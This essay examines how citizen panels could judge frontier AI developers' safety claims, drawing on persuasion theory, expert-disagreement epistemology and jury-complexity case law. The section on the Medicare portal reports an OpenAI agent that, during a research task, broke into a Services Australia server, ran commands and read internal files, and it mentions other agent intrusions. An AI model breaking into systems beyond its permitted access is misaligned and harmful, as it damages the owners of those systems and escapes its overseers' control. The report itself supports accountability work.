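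Such a test would be hard to criticise from its results, because every model that fails it is unsafe. But if approving an unsafe model is as bad as rejecting a safe one, the test doesn't help the panel. A panel that relied on the company's test would be right about 70 of the 100 models, the same number as if it had rejected them all.

A company can move in the same direction without anyone there doing these calculations. The developer in the earlier example, which left 300 longer tests out of its report, could have skipped those tests and had nothing to leave out. OpenAI had similar freedom with Astra, because it chose the protein test for dangerous biological abilities and also set the score at which it would treat the model as Critical. A panel that saw only the result could not tell whether OpenAI had chosen either one to get the answer it wanted, though the choices alone don't show that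 it did.

A stricter panel forces the company to offer a better test. All 30 safe models pass, and they must make up at least the share of passes set by the approval threshold, so the number of passes is 30 divided by that threshold.

| Chance of safety that the panel requires | Models approved out of 100 | Unsafe models among them | Share of unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 43% |
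| 75% | 40 | 10 | 14% |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 | 0.4% |

A panel can therefore gain from a rule stricter than its own standard. Suppose members think both mistakes are equally bad, but a law forbids them to approve any model with less than a 90% chance of being safe. They would then be right about 97 times in 100 instead of 70. Without the law, the company could offer the weaker test, and members would approve a model that passed, since a 50% chance of safety is good enough for them once the test is over. But the rule helps only if a sharp enough test is possible. If even the best available test leaves a 20% chance that a passing model is unsafe, a 90% rule blocks every model, including the safe ones.

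Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the company sticks to the test it announced. Drug trials come close to this, because researchers must register the design beforehand and a study that departs from it is invalid. Sticking to the test helps the company, because a panel that suspected it of reporting only the good results would give less weight to a pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the company could not gain more from any other form of communication, so 60% is the maximum. That limit holds only if the panel understands what a pass means. Members who took "passed" to mean "safe" would approve models after an even weaker test.

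### Opponents who know the same facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition among informants can make up for a listener's lack of knowledge and scepticism. Competition alone is generally not enough, since two companies that both profit from loose rules may leave out the same facts. But if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener may need little or no prior knowledge and may not need to consider their motives.

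Panel members who believe whatever evidence they see can still reach the view they would hold with all the evidence, if they hear from opposing sides with access to the same records. Suppose the company tells them about 2 failures in 1,000 tests, and they lean towards release. A safety group that wants to stop the release then tells them about the 27 failures in 300 longer tests. This gives the company a reason to prove that the longer tests were unrealistic, if it can. Whenever the members' view differs from the one they would reach with all the evidence, one side wants to correct it and can, so the members only have to keep listening until neither side has anything to add.

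Bagg's citizen oversight jury relies on this kind of contest. According to the reference article *Paul Milgrom*, such a contest works only if both sides are equally well informed and have evidence that others can verify. Frontier AI rarely meets these conditions. Neither safety groups nor rival developers have the company's test records, and any strict precedent would apply to the rivals next. Courts reduce the problem by making each side hand over relevant documents before a trial. Outside a court, the best-informed opponents are often the company's own employees, who may have to risk their jobs to speak.

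Wolitzky describes another way to use two informants, which works even if neither can prove anything. The listener questions both and, if their answers differ, chooses an outcome that both dislike. A panel could question a company's head of safety and its head of products separately, and delay the release if their accounts conflicted. Neither would then gain by lying if the other told the truth. But the two might agree on a story beforehand, and Wolitzky concedes that there may be no outcome bad enough for both.

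### More than a panel can read

In 2010, the American law professor Wendy Wagner described another route to influence, "information capture", in which an interested party can gain control over a regulator by burying it in information. She was writing about federal rulemaking, where an agency has to consider what people submit, and a company that fails to raise a point may be unable to raise it in court later. Companies therefore have good reason to submit everything they can think of, in as much technical detail as they like. Officials use up their time replying. Public-interest groups that lack the resources to read the file drop out, and the agency loses the company's opponents, who might have told it what mattered.

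A lay panel would run into this problem much sooner than a federal agency. After its agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, OpenAI began searching its own records for similar incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the records total around 50 petabytes. OpenAI was using AI models and about 7,000 specialised chips to search them, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If the company gave all of these records to twenty citizens, they would learn nothing despite the full disclosure.

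A page limit on briefings doesn't solve the problem, because the company can fill the pages with its most favourable evidence. Milgrom's 1981 article shows that if a customer can take in only a few pieces of evidence, the salesman presents the best ones. The customer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown, but still learns less than from seeing everything. The best ten of 300 test runs may look almost perfect whether the model is good or mediocre, so somebody other than the company has to choose the ten. Panel members could ask for runs drawn at random, which requires no expertise, but they would still need to know that the company was drawing from the full set.

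### Facebook's cross-check programme

Facebook, now Meta, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The board's members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, so on technical matters they resemble a lay body. They can ask the company questions, but the company holds the records.

In January 2021, Facebook asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump. It did not mention cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Facebook removed them. The board learned about it only after asking whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. When the board later asked how often cross-check led to mistakes, Facebook said it wasn't feasible to report this because the system covered only "a small number of decisions". In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents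 that cross-check had included at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board concluded in October that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook said the number of decisions seemed small to teams that handle millions a day, but accepted that the phrase could mislead.

Dye's theory fits the first stage well. The board could not treat silence about cross-check as a bad sign, because it did not know Facebook had anything to disclose. The reply about "a small number of decisions" was closer to cheap talk. It was vague, the board couldn't check it, and Facebook could defend it as true. The information came out when Frances Haugen, a former employee who had copied internal documents before she left, gave them to the newspaper. Board members had lacked the figure of 5.8 million users, but they needed no technical training to see why it mattered.

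### OpenAI's directors

Company directors have far stronger powers than most proposals would give a lay body. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also accused Altman of not telling the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and of giving directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times.

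OpenAI's new leadership disputed the significance of this. WilmerHale, a law firm the company had hired, reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. But the review doesn't settle whether Toner's board was well enough informed to do its job, because directors can lack information they need to oversee safety even if no particular product worries them.

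Two incidents in *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, show how much it matters to know that a record exists. According to Hagey, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner knew that approvals leave a paper trail, so she could ask for the paperwork, which showed that the panel had approved only one. In the other incident, Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The directors had no reason to look into the test until an employee stopped one of them in a corridor and asked about it.

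The board had expertise, since Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a member. This is a reason to doubt that adding a few scientists to a citizens' panel would be enough to keep it informed.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told Services Australia on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare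 breach* reported that documents the government released in November put the discovery no later than 12 August, at least four weeks before OpenAI told the agency.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". This is a reasonable explanation for some delay, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is still checking or hoping nobody will notice. Australian officials had no reason to expect a message, so the silence gave them no cause for suspicion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. He apologised and said that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

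The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. A deadline would make "we are still checking" a weaker excuse for delay. But if the deadline is counted from when the company discovers an incident, officials still need some way to find out when that was.

The case also counts against a purely cynical reading of these theories, because OpenAI reported bad news that it could probably have kept to itself. It was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face and may have judged that a later leak would do more damage, or its staff may have thought that Australia ought to know. Dye's theory leaves out both motives.

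What the company wrote and where it sent it affected how quickly anyone reacted. In a fairly full account, the company reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server and had read some internal files. But the email arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. After confirming the flaw, they rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

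The government was responsible for those nine days of delay. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may have had good reason, since investigators were still going through the logs. But a lay body that relied on Services Australia for its information would have depended on two organisations that both had something to lose from publicity.

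Anthropic told the same committee that it had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic searched thoroughly. OpenAI found its incidents by searching a huge number of old records, and was publicly scolded for what it found. If a panel punishes companies for what they report without asking how thoroughly they searched, it will favor the company that searched least.

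## How a non-expert can choose between experts

A panel that distrusts a company's briefing can invite another expert to contradict it, but then it has to decide which of the two to believe. In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a famous judge, argued that juries are in no position to do this. Courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, but jurors would need that knowledge to choose well when the experts disagree. They have to choose between two statements "each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Hans 2025, *Juries Judging Science*).

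Hans gives the current example of the trials over the weedkiller Roundup. Scientists testifying for each side contradict each other about whether it caused a user's cancer. Some juries have found for the users and others for the manufacturer, Monsanto. After one verdict against Monsanto, the judge wrote that the trial had produced credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate.

Giving the choice to someone more distinguished does not remove the difficulty. Saks (2023) points out that judges face the same dilemma when they decide which testimony is sound enough for a jury to hear, and he considers judging witnesses by their "credibility" more of an illusion than a solution. A government minister or a professor of another subject would be no better able to choose, so Hand's paradox is an objection to relying on anyone outside the field, whether or not they were chosen by lottery.

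### What a novice can observe

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice could have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert first. Plato had raised a similar question about telling a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman thought John Hardwig was too pessimistic in arguing in 1985 that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. A juror who did not see a crime can still compare two eyewitnesses by finding out whether each was there and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, a panel that cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds to think those reasons are better than a rival's.

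Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a non-expert can use to choose between experts: the arguments the experts make against each other, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The experts' arguments are of limited help, because many of the claims in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check whether they are true. A novice also can't judge how strongly the claims support the conclusion. But a panel can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He gives less weight to quick and fluent answers, since coaching can produce those. Scott Brewer, a legal scholar, adds that a convincing manner is an especially poor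 guide where people pay high prices for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a simpler test of the same kind, which is to check whether someone responds to counter-evidence or just repeats the claim. Someone who rejects evolution claims that there are no fossils of animals halfway between two species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats that there are no such fossils. Anyone can see that he has not responded. But Anderson accepts that a layperson could not have faulted him this way if he had falsely replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. The test therefore identifies only people who don't invent an answer, and a company that prepares its witnesses will have one ready.

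### Ten experts and one source

A panel that can't settle a dispute from the arguments may count the experts on each side. Goldman warns against this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the panel has heard the guru, it learns nothing more from hearing his followers.

Suppose a panel thinks that a model's safeguards are equally likely to hold or to fail. It consults modestly reliable experts, who each predict failure 60% of the time if the safeguards will fail and 40% of the time if they will hold. A prediction of failure is 1.5 times as likely if the safeguards will fail as if they will hold, so one such prediction moves the panel's odds of failure from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or a 60% chance. If ten experts run their own tests and all predict failure, the panel can multiply by 1.5 ten times, which gives odds of about 58:1.

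Now suppose that only one expert ran a test and the other nine believed her. The weight that each of the nine adds is

P(follower agrees, given that the source is right) ÷ P(follower agrees, given that the source is wrong).

Pure followers agree with their source whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement doesn't change the odds that she is right. The same is true of followers who agree only 80% of the time, if they agree equally often in both cases. Goldman calls such people non-discriminating reflectors. Followers who check her work, even badly, add some evidence. If each agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 80% when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.125, and nine of them together nearly triple the odds.

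| What the panel hears | Odds of failure | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One expert predicts failure | 1.5:1 | 60% |
| Ten independent experts predict failure | 58:1 | 98% |
| One predicts failure and nine repeat it | 1.5:1 | 60% |
| One predicts failure and nine agree after a weak check | 4.3:1 | 81% |
| One predicts failure, nine repeat it, and three independent experts predict that the safeguards will hold | 0.44:1 | 31% |

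In the last row, three experts outweigh ten. The panel would go badly wrong if it just counted experts. It could avoid this by asking each expert, "How do you know?"

A non-expert could assume that experts are independent unless something suggests otherwise, as the philosopher John Pollock proposed to Goldman. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field very often share influences, even when neither has influenced the other directly.

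In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) objects that followers can add weight to an expert's view even if they check nothing. He agrees that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but not for Goldman's reason. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retell his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know her record trust her forecasts, their trust is evidence for those forecasts, because people who are bad at predicting the weather may still be good at judging forecasters.

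This effect can be large. Suppose the panel thinks its one source is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). It should expect her to be right 70% of the time. If nine people who have studied her record rely on her, and this raises the panel's confidence that she is good to 90%, it should expect her to be right 86% of the time. Alexandra (2014), reviewing a later book by Coady, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, they would know which colleagues to take it from.

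Goldman could answer that these nine people are not mere reflectors by his own definition. Because they follow good sources more often than useless ones, and good sources are right more often, they are somewhat more likely to agree when the claim is true. On that reading, Goldman and Coady disagree less about the arithmetic than about how often real followers choose their leaders well. Coady sees some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with what economists call information cascades, in which people copy those who chose before them and ignore their own evidence. A long line of followers may then reflect the judgement of only the first two or three.

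Frontier AI adds a problem that neither example quite captures, because outside experts often rely on the company's own data. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher in this debate, distinguishes complete dependence on a source from partial dependence. Two specialists who are both convinced by the same new book depend on it only partly, because each has also used their own expertise, so the second opinion still adds some evidence. Outside researchers who comment on OpenAI's tests of Astra are often in this position. Their agreement can reassure a panel that OpenAI reasoned well from its data, but not that the data are complete. If there is one chance in ten that a company's figures are misleading, having a thousand experts read them can't reduce that risk. To do that, someone has to run a separate test or inspect the original records.

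### Credentials

Degrees, prizes and professional posts are appraisals by other experts. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those members consider basic. Credentials therefore have the same weakness as counting how many experts agree, since a guru could found a college and certify followers who simply repeat his views. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

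Public trust is an even weaker credential. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argued in 2025 that people have expert authority only if the public regards them as experts. Watson (2025) objects in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Whoever is right about authority in general, a panel can't choose experts by how much the public trusts them, because the panel is trying to find out whom to trust.

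### Interests and biases

A novice can often find out who pays an expert relatively easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Researchers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of their reports, while those funded by drug companies did so in 5%.

This gap justifies suspicion, but it doesn't show that the company-funded researchers were wrong. Companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising, or leave disappointing results unpublished.

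*Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, by Alexander Guerrero, counts professional and personal interests as well as financial ones. An expert who has warned of disaster for ten years has a reputation to protect, and so does one who has spent ten years mocking the warnings. If both experts have something at stake, evidence about their interests helps a non-expert choose between them only to the extent that one has more at stake.

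Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. A novice who asks a third expert from the same field will hear the same exaggeration.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Hardly anybody can check the prediction now, but on that day everyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it was right. Novices can therefore recognise someone who repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, without understanding the method. Similarly, car owners can judge a repair by whether the car starts. And if novices have good reason to trust some experts, they can extend a little of that trust to people those experts have trained or recommend.

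A good record is hard to achieve by luck if each question has many possible answers, but much easier if the questions are yes-or-no. If 1,000 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about 31 will get all five right, and a company looking for a witness could choose one of them. The panel would need to know how many people made predictions and whether the witness also made predictions that failed.

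Goldman concedes that novices only occasionally have access to the records they need. Jurors can't leave the courtroom to look up how often a witness has been right, but a standing panel with a small research budget could check.

### Anderson's accessible signs

Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that anyone with a secondary education and internet access can judge whom to believe on a scientific question that matters for public policy. They have to ask whether the speakers have the relevant expertise, are honest, and answer criticism from other experts, and then whether those who pass these tests agree.

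She ranks speakers' expertise on an eight-step scale, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists from other fields in the middle, and leaders of the field with major prizes at the top. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, selective use of statistics and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. People avoid accountability if they refuse to share data without good reason, go to the press before making their case to other experts, or keep repeating claims that others have refuted. A layperson can check whether there is a consensus by looking at reviews of the published research, surveys of experts and reports by scientific academies.

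Anderson tried this on climate change, using only sources she could reach from the first few results of a web search. One review she found had classified scientific papers on the climate and reported that 75% accepted that humans were warming the planet, 25% took no position and none rejected the idea. She concludes that people who doubt the consensus could have recognised it, and blames their failure on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings threaten one's values. A citizens' panel might do better on some of these counts, because its members have time to read and must talk to people outside their own circle.

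Critics can reply that climate science is an easy case, because thousands of researchers in many countries had worked on it for decades, with data that no single company controlled. In a young field there may be no consensus, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until one exists. A panel with a veto can't follow that advice as a news reader can, because a model will either go on sale or stay in the laboratory while the panel waits.

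Concentrated funding also makes other signs less useful for choosing between experts. Much of what anyone knows about Astra comes from documents that OpenAI published without the review by independent scientists that Anderson looks for. OpenAI can reasonably say that full details of some tests would help attackers, but the panel can't easily tell whether that is its real reason for withholding them. Applying the rule against conflicts of interest strictly would exclude the company's staff and paid testers, and leave the panel with experts who had never examined the model before its release.

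### Disagreement and money among AI experts

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the research behind modern AI. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. LeCun has long said that fears of AI wiping out humanity are overblown. All three rank at the top of Anderson's scale of expertise, so a non-expert can't use it to choose between them.

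Her method for finding a consensus clearly shows that none exists on the largest question, whether humans could lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired and about 100 experts helped write, reported that some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest probability but deserved attention because of its severity. Narrower questions can have firmer answers. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. A panel could therefore be fairly confident that determined attackers will get past a new model's safeguards, even while experts disagree about how much harm would follow.

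The experts' financial interests don't divide neatly between the two sides. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion in shares, so a scientist there who argues for delay may be arguing against a large personal gain. LeCun left Meta around the end of that year to found a company developing an alternative to today's language models, and he would benefit if investors lost faith in them. Bengio leads a nonprofit whose donors include people worried about catastrophic risk. None of this shows that they are insincere, but a panel could still give extra weight to experts who speak against their own interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his warnings, but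 weaker evidence that they were correct.

Outside testers often have ties to the companies as well, such as OpenAI's right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In January 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about its arrangement with OpenAI over FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. A panel that asked only whether an "independent" body had written the test would have missed these ties. It would have done better to ask who paid, who saw the questions beforehand and who could block publication.

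### AI forecasts that have come due

Some predictions about AI have become checkable in Goldman's sense. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other subjects, when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, though the specialists' was closer.

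Experts have also erred in the other direction. In an experiment that METR published the same month, experienced programmers worked on real tasks with and without AI tools. Machine-learning experts had predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 38%, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. Those tools date from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. But it shows that people who understand how a system works can misjudge the effects when others use it, and a panel often needs to know those effects.

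An expert who makes good predictions about exams and programming might not make good ones about catastrophe. When the institute reviewed its 2022 forecasts in 2025, it found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose a panel finds two experts equally credible, and one puts the risk of an AI disaster at 1% a year while the other puts it at 0.1%. After three years without a disaster, the panel should be only about 51% confident in the expert who gave the lower figure.

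A panel can learn more by asking experts for predictions it can soon check. For example, before a release, each expert could write down how likely it is that outsiders will publish a way around the safeguards within 30 days, or that the company will withdraw a feature within three months. Members need no training to see who was right. But a jury that sits for two weeks would disband before the outcomes were known, so a longer-lasting body would have to keep the scores and pass them on to the next panel. It would also have to choose the questions itself, because a company could give its witnesses a good record by having them predict outcomes that were never in doubt.

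## Whether courts should let juries decide technically complex cases

If jurors cannot choose between experts, as Learned Hand argued, courts could have judges decide technically complex cases instead. Several American judges took large business cases away from juries in the late 1970s because they thought no jury could understand the evidence. But the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in civil "suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars, and its text makes no exception for difficult cases. The judges relied on an unwritten one, which lawyers call the complexity exception.

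### Footnote 10

The Ninth Circuit's *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979) arose from the collapse of U.S. Financial, a property company. Its reported assets grew from $338,795 in 1962 to more than $310 million in 1971, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 1973. Investors brought about twenty suits against the company, its insiders, underwriters, lawyers and accountants. Deciding the suits would require working through seven years of accounts, in which subsidiaries sometimes resold property to one another and each reported a profit. The trial was expected to take two years. In 1977 the trial judge struck out every demand for a jury, although no party had asked him to.

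The trial judge relied on an old division between English courts. Common-law courts used juries and awarded damages, while courts of equity generally sat without juries and offered other remedies, such as orders to stop doing something, when damages would not be adequate. American judges still ask which kind of court would have heard an issue in 1791, when the Seventh Amendment took effect, because only common-law issues carry a right to a jury. The judge reasoned that a jury that can't understand a case can't provide an adequate remedy, so a case too complex for a jury belongs in equity.

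He found support in *Ross v. Bernhard*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision about shareholders who sued on behalf of their company. In footnote 10, the Court listed three considerations that determine whether an issue is one of common law: how courts treated such issues before common law and equity merged in 1938, what remedy the parties want, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court did not explain the reference to juries' abilities or apply it in *Ross*. Even so, by the end of 1979, three of the five other trial courts that had faced the question had accepted a complexity exception.

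### Why the Ninth Circuit kept the jury

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the judge's order. On equity, it held that the right to a jury depends on the nature of each issue, not on the case as a whole. The investors wanted damages for fraud and negligence, which common-law courts had always handled. A fraud claim did not become an equitable claim because deciding it required reading accounts.

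The Ninth Circuit also doubted that the Supreme Court would use a footnote to overturn almost two hundred years of practice. No earlier Supreme Court decision had made the right to a jury depend on jurors' abilities. The Court had considered the Seventh Amendment in depth at least five times since *Ross* without mentioning those abilities.

Finally, the defendants argued that a jury unable to follow the case would deny them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The Ninth Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that they had a right to a competent fact-finder, but denied that the case was too complex or that jurors were incompetent. It reasoned that cases usually become simpler before trial because judges dismiss weak claims, the parties agree on some facts, and lawyers summarise the documents. The twenty suits had already shrunk to six active ones.

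A computer-industry case, *ILC Peripherals v. IBM*, was harder to dismiss. The jury had deadlocked after nineteen days of deliberation. When the judge asked whether juries should hear such cases, the foreman replied that they could if the jury was "both a computer technician, a lawyer, an economist". The Ninth Circuit sympathised, but pointed out that judges generally know no more about computers or economics than jurors do, so lawyers have to teach them too. It added that nobody had yet shown that one judge finds facts better than a group of citizens.

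It also saw no workable way to limit which cases would be excluded. If courts excluded juries from cases about company accounts, they would have to consider excluding them from tax cases, and then from plane crash cases, where experts argue over metallurgy. Judges could already order a new trial if a verdict went against the weight of the evidence.

### Why the Third Circuit allowed an exception

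A year later the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, accepted the due process argument in *Japanese Electronic Products*. American television makers had accused Japanese rivals of conspiring to drive them out of business by selling sets in the United States at very low prices. The trial was expected to last a year.

*Non-jury Trial of Civil Litigation* (Pope, 1981) defends the Third Circuit's ruling and quotes its main steps. The court reasoned that due process requires whoever decides a case to apply the law to the facts rationally. If jurors can't do that, they fall back on their own sense of what is right, and the result is "indistinguishable from arbitrary and unprincipled decisionmaking". The court thought a judge would do better, because judges are experienced in digesting large amounts of evidence, separating the issues and assessing expert witnesses. It did not think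 correcting verdicts afterwards would be enough, since a judge can reject a verdict only if it has too little support, and a wrong verdict may have enough. It concluded that due process rules out a jury when jurors could not reasonably understand the evidence and the legal rules, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether that was true here.

Judge Gibbons dissented, partly because he doubted that anyone could effectively review a judge's decision to exclude the jury. An appeals court would hesitate to order a new trial after a long one with no other errors. Pope replies that most judges like juries and use them whenever they can. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't help a party whose judge isn't like that.

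### Lempert's objection

In *Civil Juries and Complex Cases* (1981), the American law professor Richard Lempert objected that supporters of the exception relied on empirical claims that nobody had tested. The Third Circuit's argument depends on two such claims: that juries fail in very complex cases, and that judges fail less often in the same cases. If both fail equally often, removing the jury from these cases gives up a constitutional right for no benefit.

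The Ninth Circuit had a similar problem, since it declared juries competent in complex cases while admitting that there had been little research on jurors' abilities. Lempert's objection therefore weakens both opinions, especially the one that would take away a right.

The arguments about teaching are also hard to settle without evidence. Patrick Higginbotham, a federal judge in Texas, suggested in 1977 that lawyers who can't explain a case to laypeople may not understand it themselves. Pope answers that a physics professor who can explain an advanced concept to physics students may still fail with twelve-year-olds, because the concept is too hard for them. Either could be right about a given piece of evidence. The number of failed hacking attempts in a test is easy to explain, but the reasons for thinking a model would behave differently outside the test may not be.

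Pope's list of a judge's advantages is more useful for designing a lay panel than for choosing between judge and jury. Judges have experience and, Pope thinks, usually greater intelligence, but they also have law clerks, transcripts and the chance to question witnesses. A court could give jurors most of those aids, and a law could give them to a lay panel.

### Smaller questions for juries

The Supreme Court declined to hear the *U.S. Financial* case in 1980 and has never resolved the disagreement between the two appeals courts. Instead, judges have taken over some questions that juries might have decided.

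No jury heard the television makers' case. The trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The Third Circuit disagreed, but in *Matsushita* (1986) the Supreme Court sided largely with the Japanese companies, five to four. The majority thought the alleged plot made little economic sense. The Japanese companies would have had to lose money for years in the hope of a monopoly later, and after two decades they still didn't have one. The American companies therefore needed evidence that tended to exclude an innocent explanation, such as ordinary competition. The dissenting justices thought a jury should weigh an economist's report that supported the American companies.

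Judges have screened scientific witnesses more closely since *Daubert* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to admit scientific testimony only if it is relevant and its methods are reliable. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested a theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried that the ruling would require judges to become amateur scientists. In *Daubert*, the families' experts did not pass the test, so no jury heard them.

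*Markman* (1996) concerned a patent on a system for tracking clothes at a dry cleaner's. A jury found that a rival had copied it, but the judge overruled them because he read the word "inventory" in the patent more narrowly. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges should decide what the terms of a patent mean. The Court found no clear answer in history, so it considered who would do the job better and chose judges, who are trained to interpret documents and can do so more consistently. The reasoning resembles that in footnote 10, but it applies to one issue rather than a whole case. A jury can still decide whether a product infringes the patent, although the judge's definition may leave the jury little to decide.

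These decisions don't show that judges understand economics, medicine or engineering better than jurors do. But judges usually give reasons, which an appeals court can check for mistakes, whereas a jury usually announces only its verdict. Screening also has a drawback that jurors can't see, because they never learn what the judge kept from them. If company staff did the screening for an AI panel, its members wouldn't know what had been kept from them either, and they would have no independent judge to protect them.

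A case about a frontier developer shows how narrow a jury's question can be. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company, claiming it had abandoned its original purpose as a charity. In May 2026 an advisory jury of nine, whose answer did not bind the judge, took about two hours to decide only whether the suit came too late. A late suit fails whatever its merits, so the jurors did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. They needed to know when certain things happened and when Musk could have found out, but not how AI works. The case is good evidence that ordinary people can answer this kind of question in a dispute over a frontier developer, but it doesn't show how they would have handled the rest of the case.

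### Serious fraud in England

In England, the same argument has been about criminal fraud trials. In 1986 a government committee chaired by Lord Roskill, a senior judge, recommended replacing the jury in complex fraud cases with a judge and two lay members with relevant expertise. The committee believed that many jurors could not follow such cases, but it had little direct evidence because a 1981 law prohibited asking jurors about their deliberations. One committee member dissented, and Parliament did not adopt the proposal.

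In 2003 Parliament passed a law that would have let a judge try a serious fraud case alone if its length or complexity would put too great a burden on a jury. Both Houses had to give further approval before the power could take effect. They never did, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

A trial over alleged corruption in contracts for London's Jubilee Line extension began in 2003 and collapsed in 2005, after 21 months, without a verdict. The collapse gave critics of juries a vivid example, but it showed only that a trial can last too long for twelve people to see it through. Jurors interviewed for an official review had followed the evidence well, and the review mainly blamed how the case had been prepared and managed.

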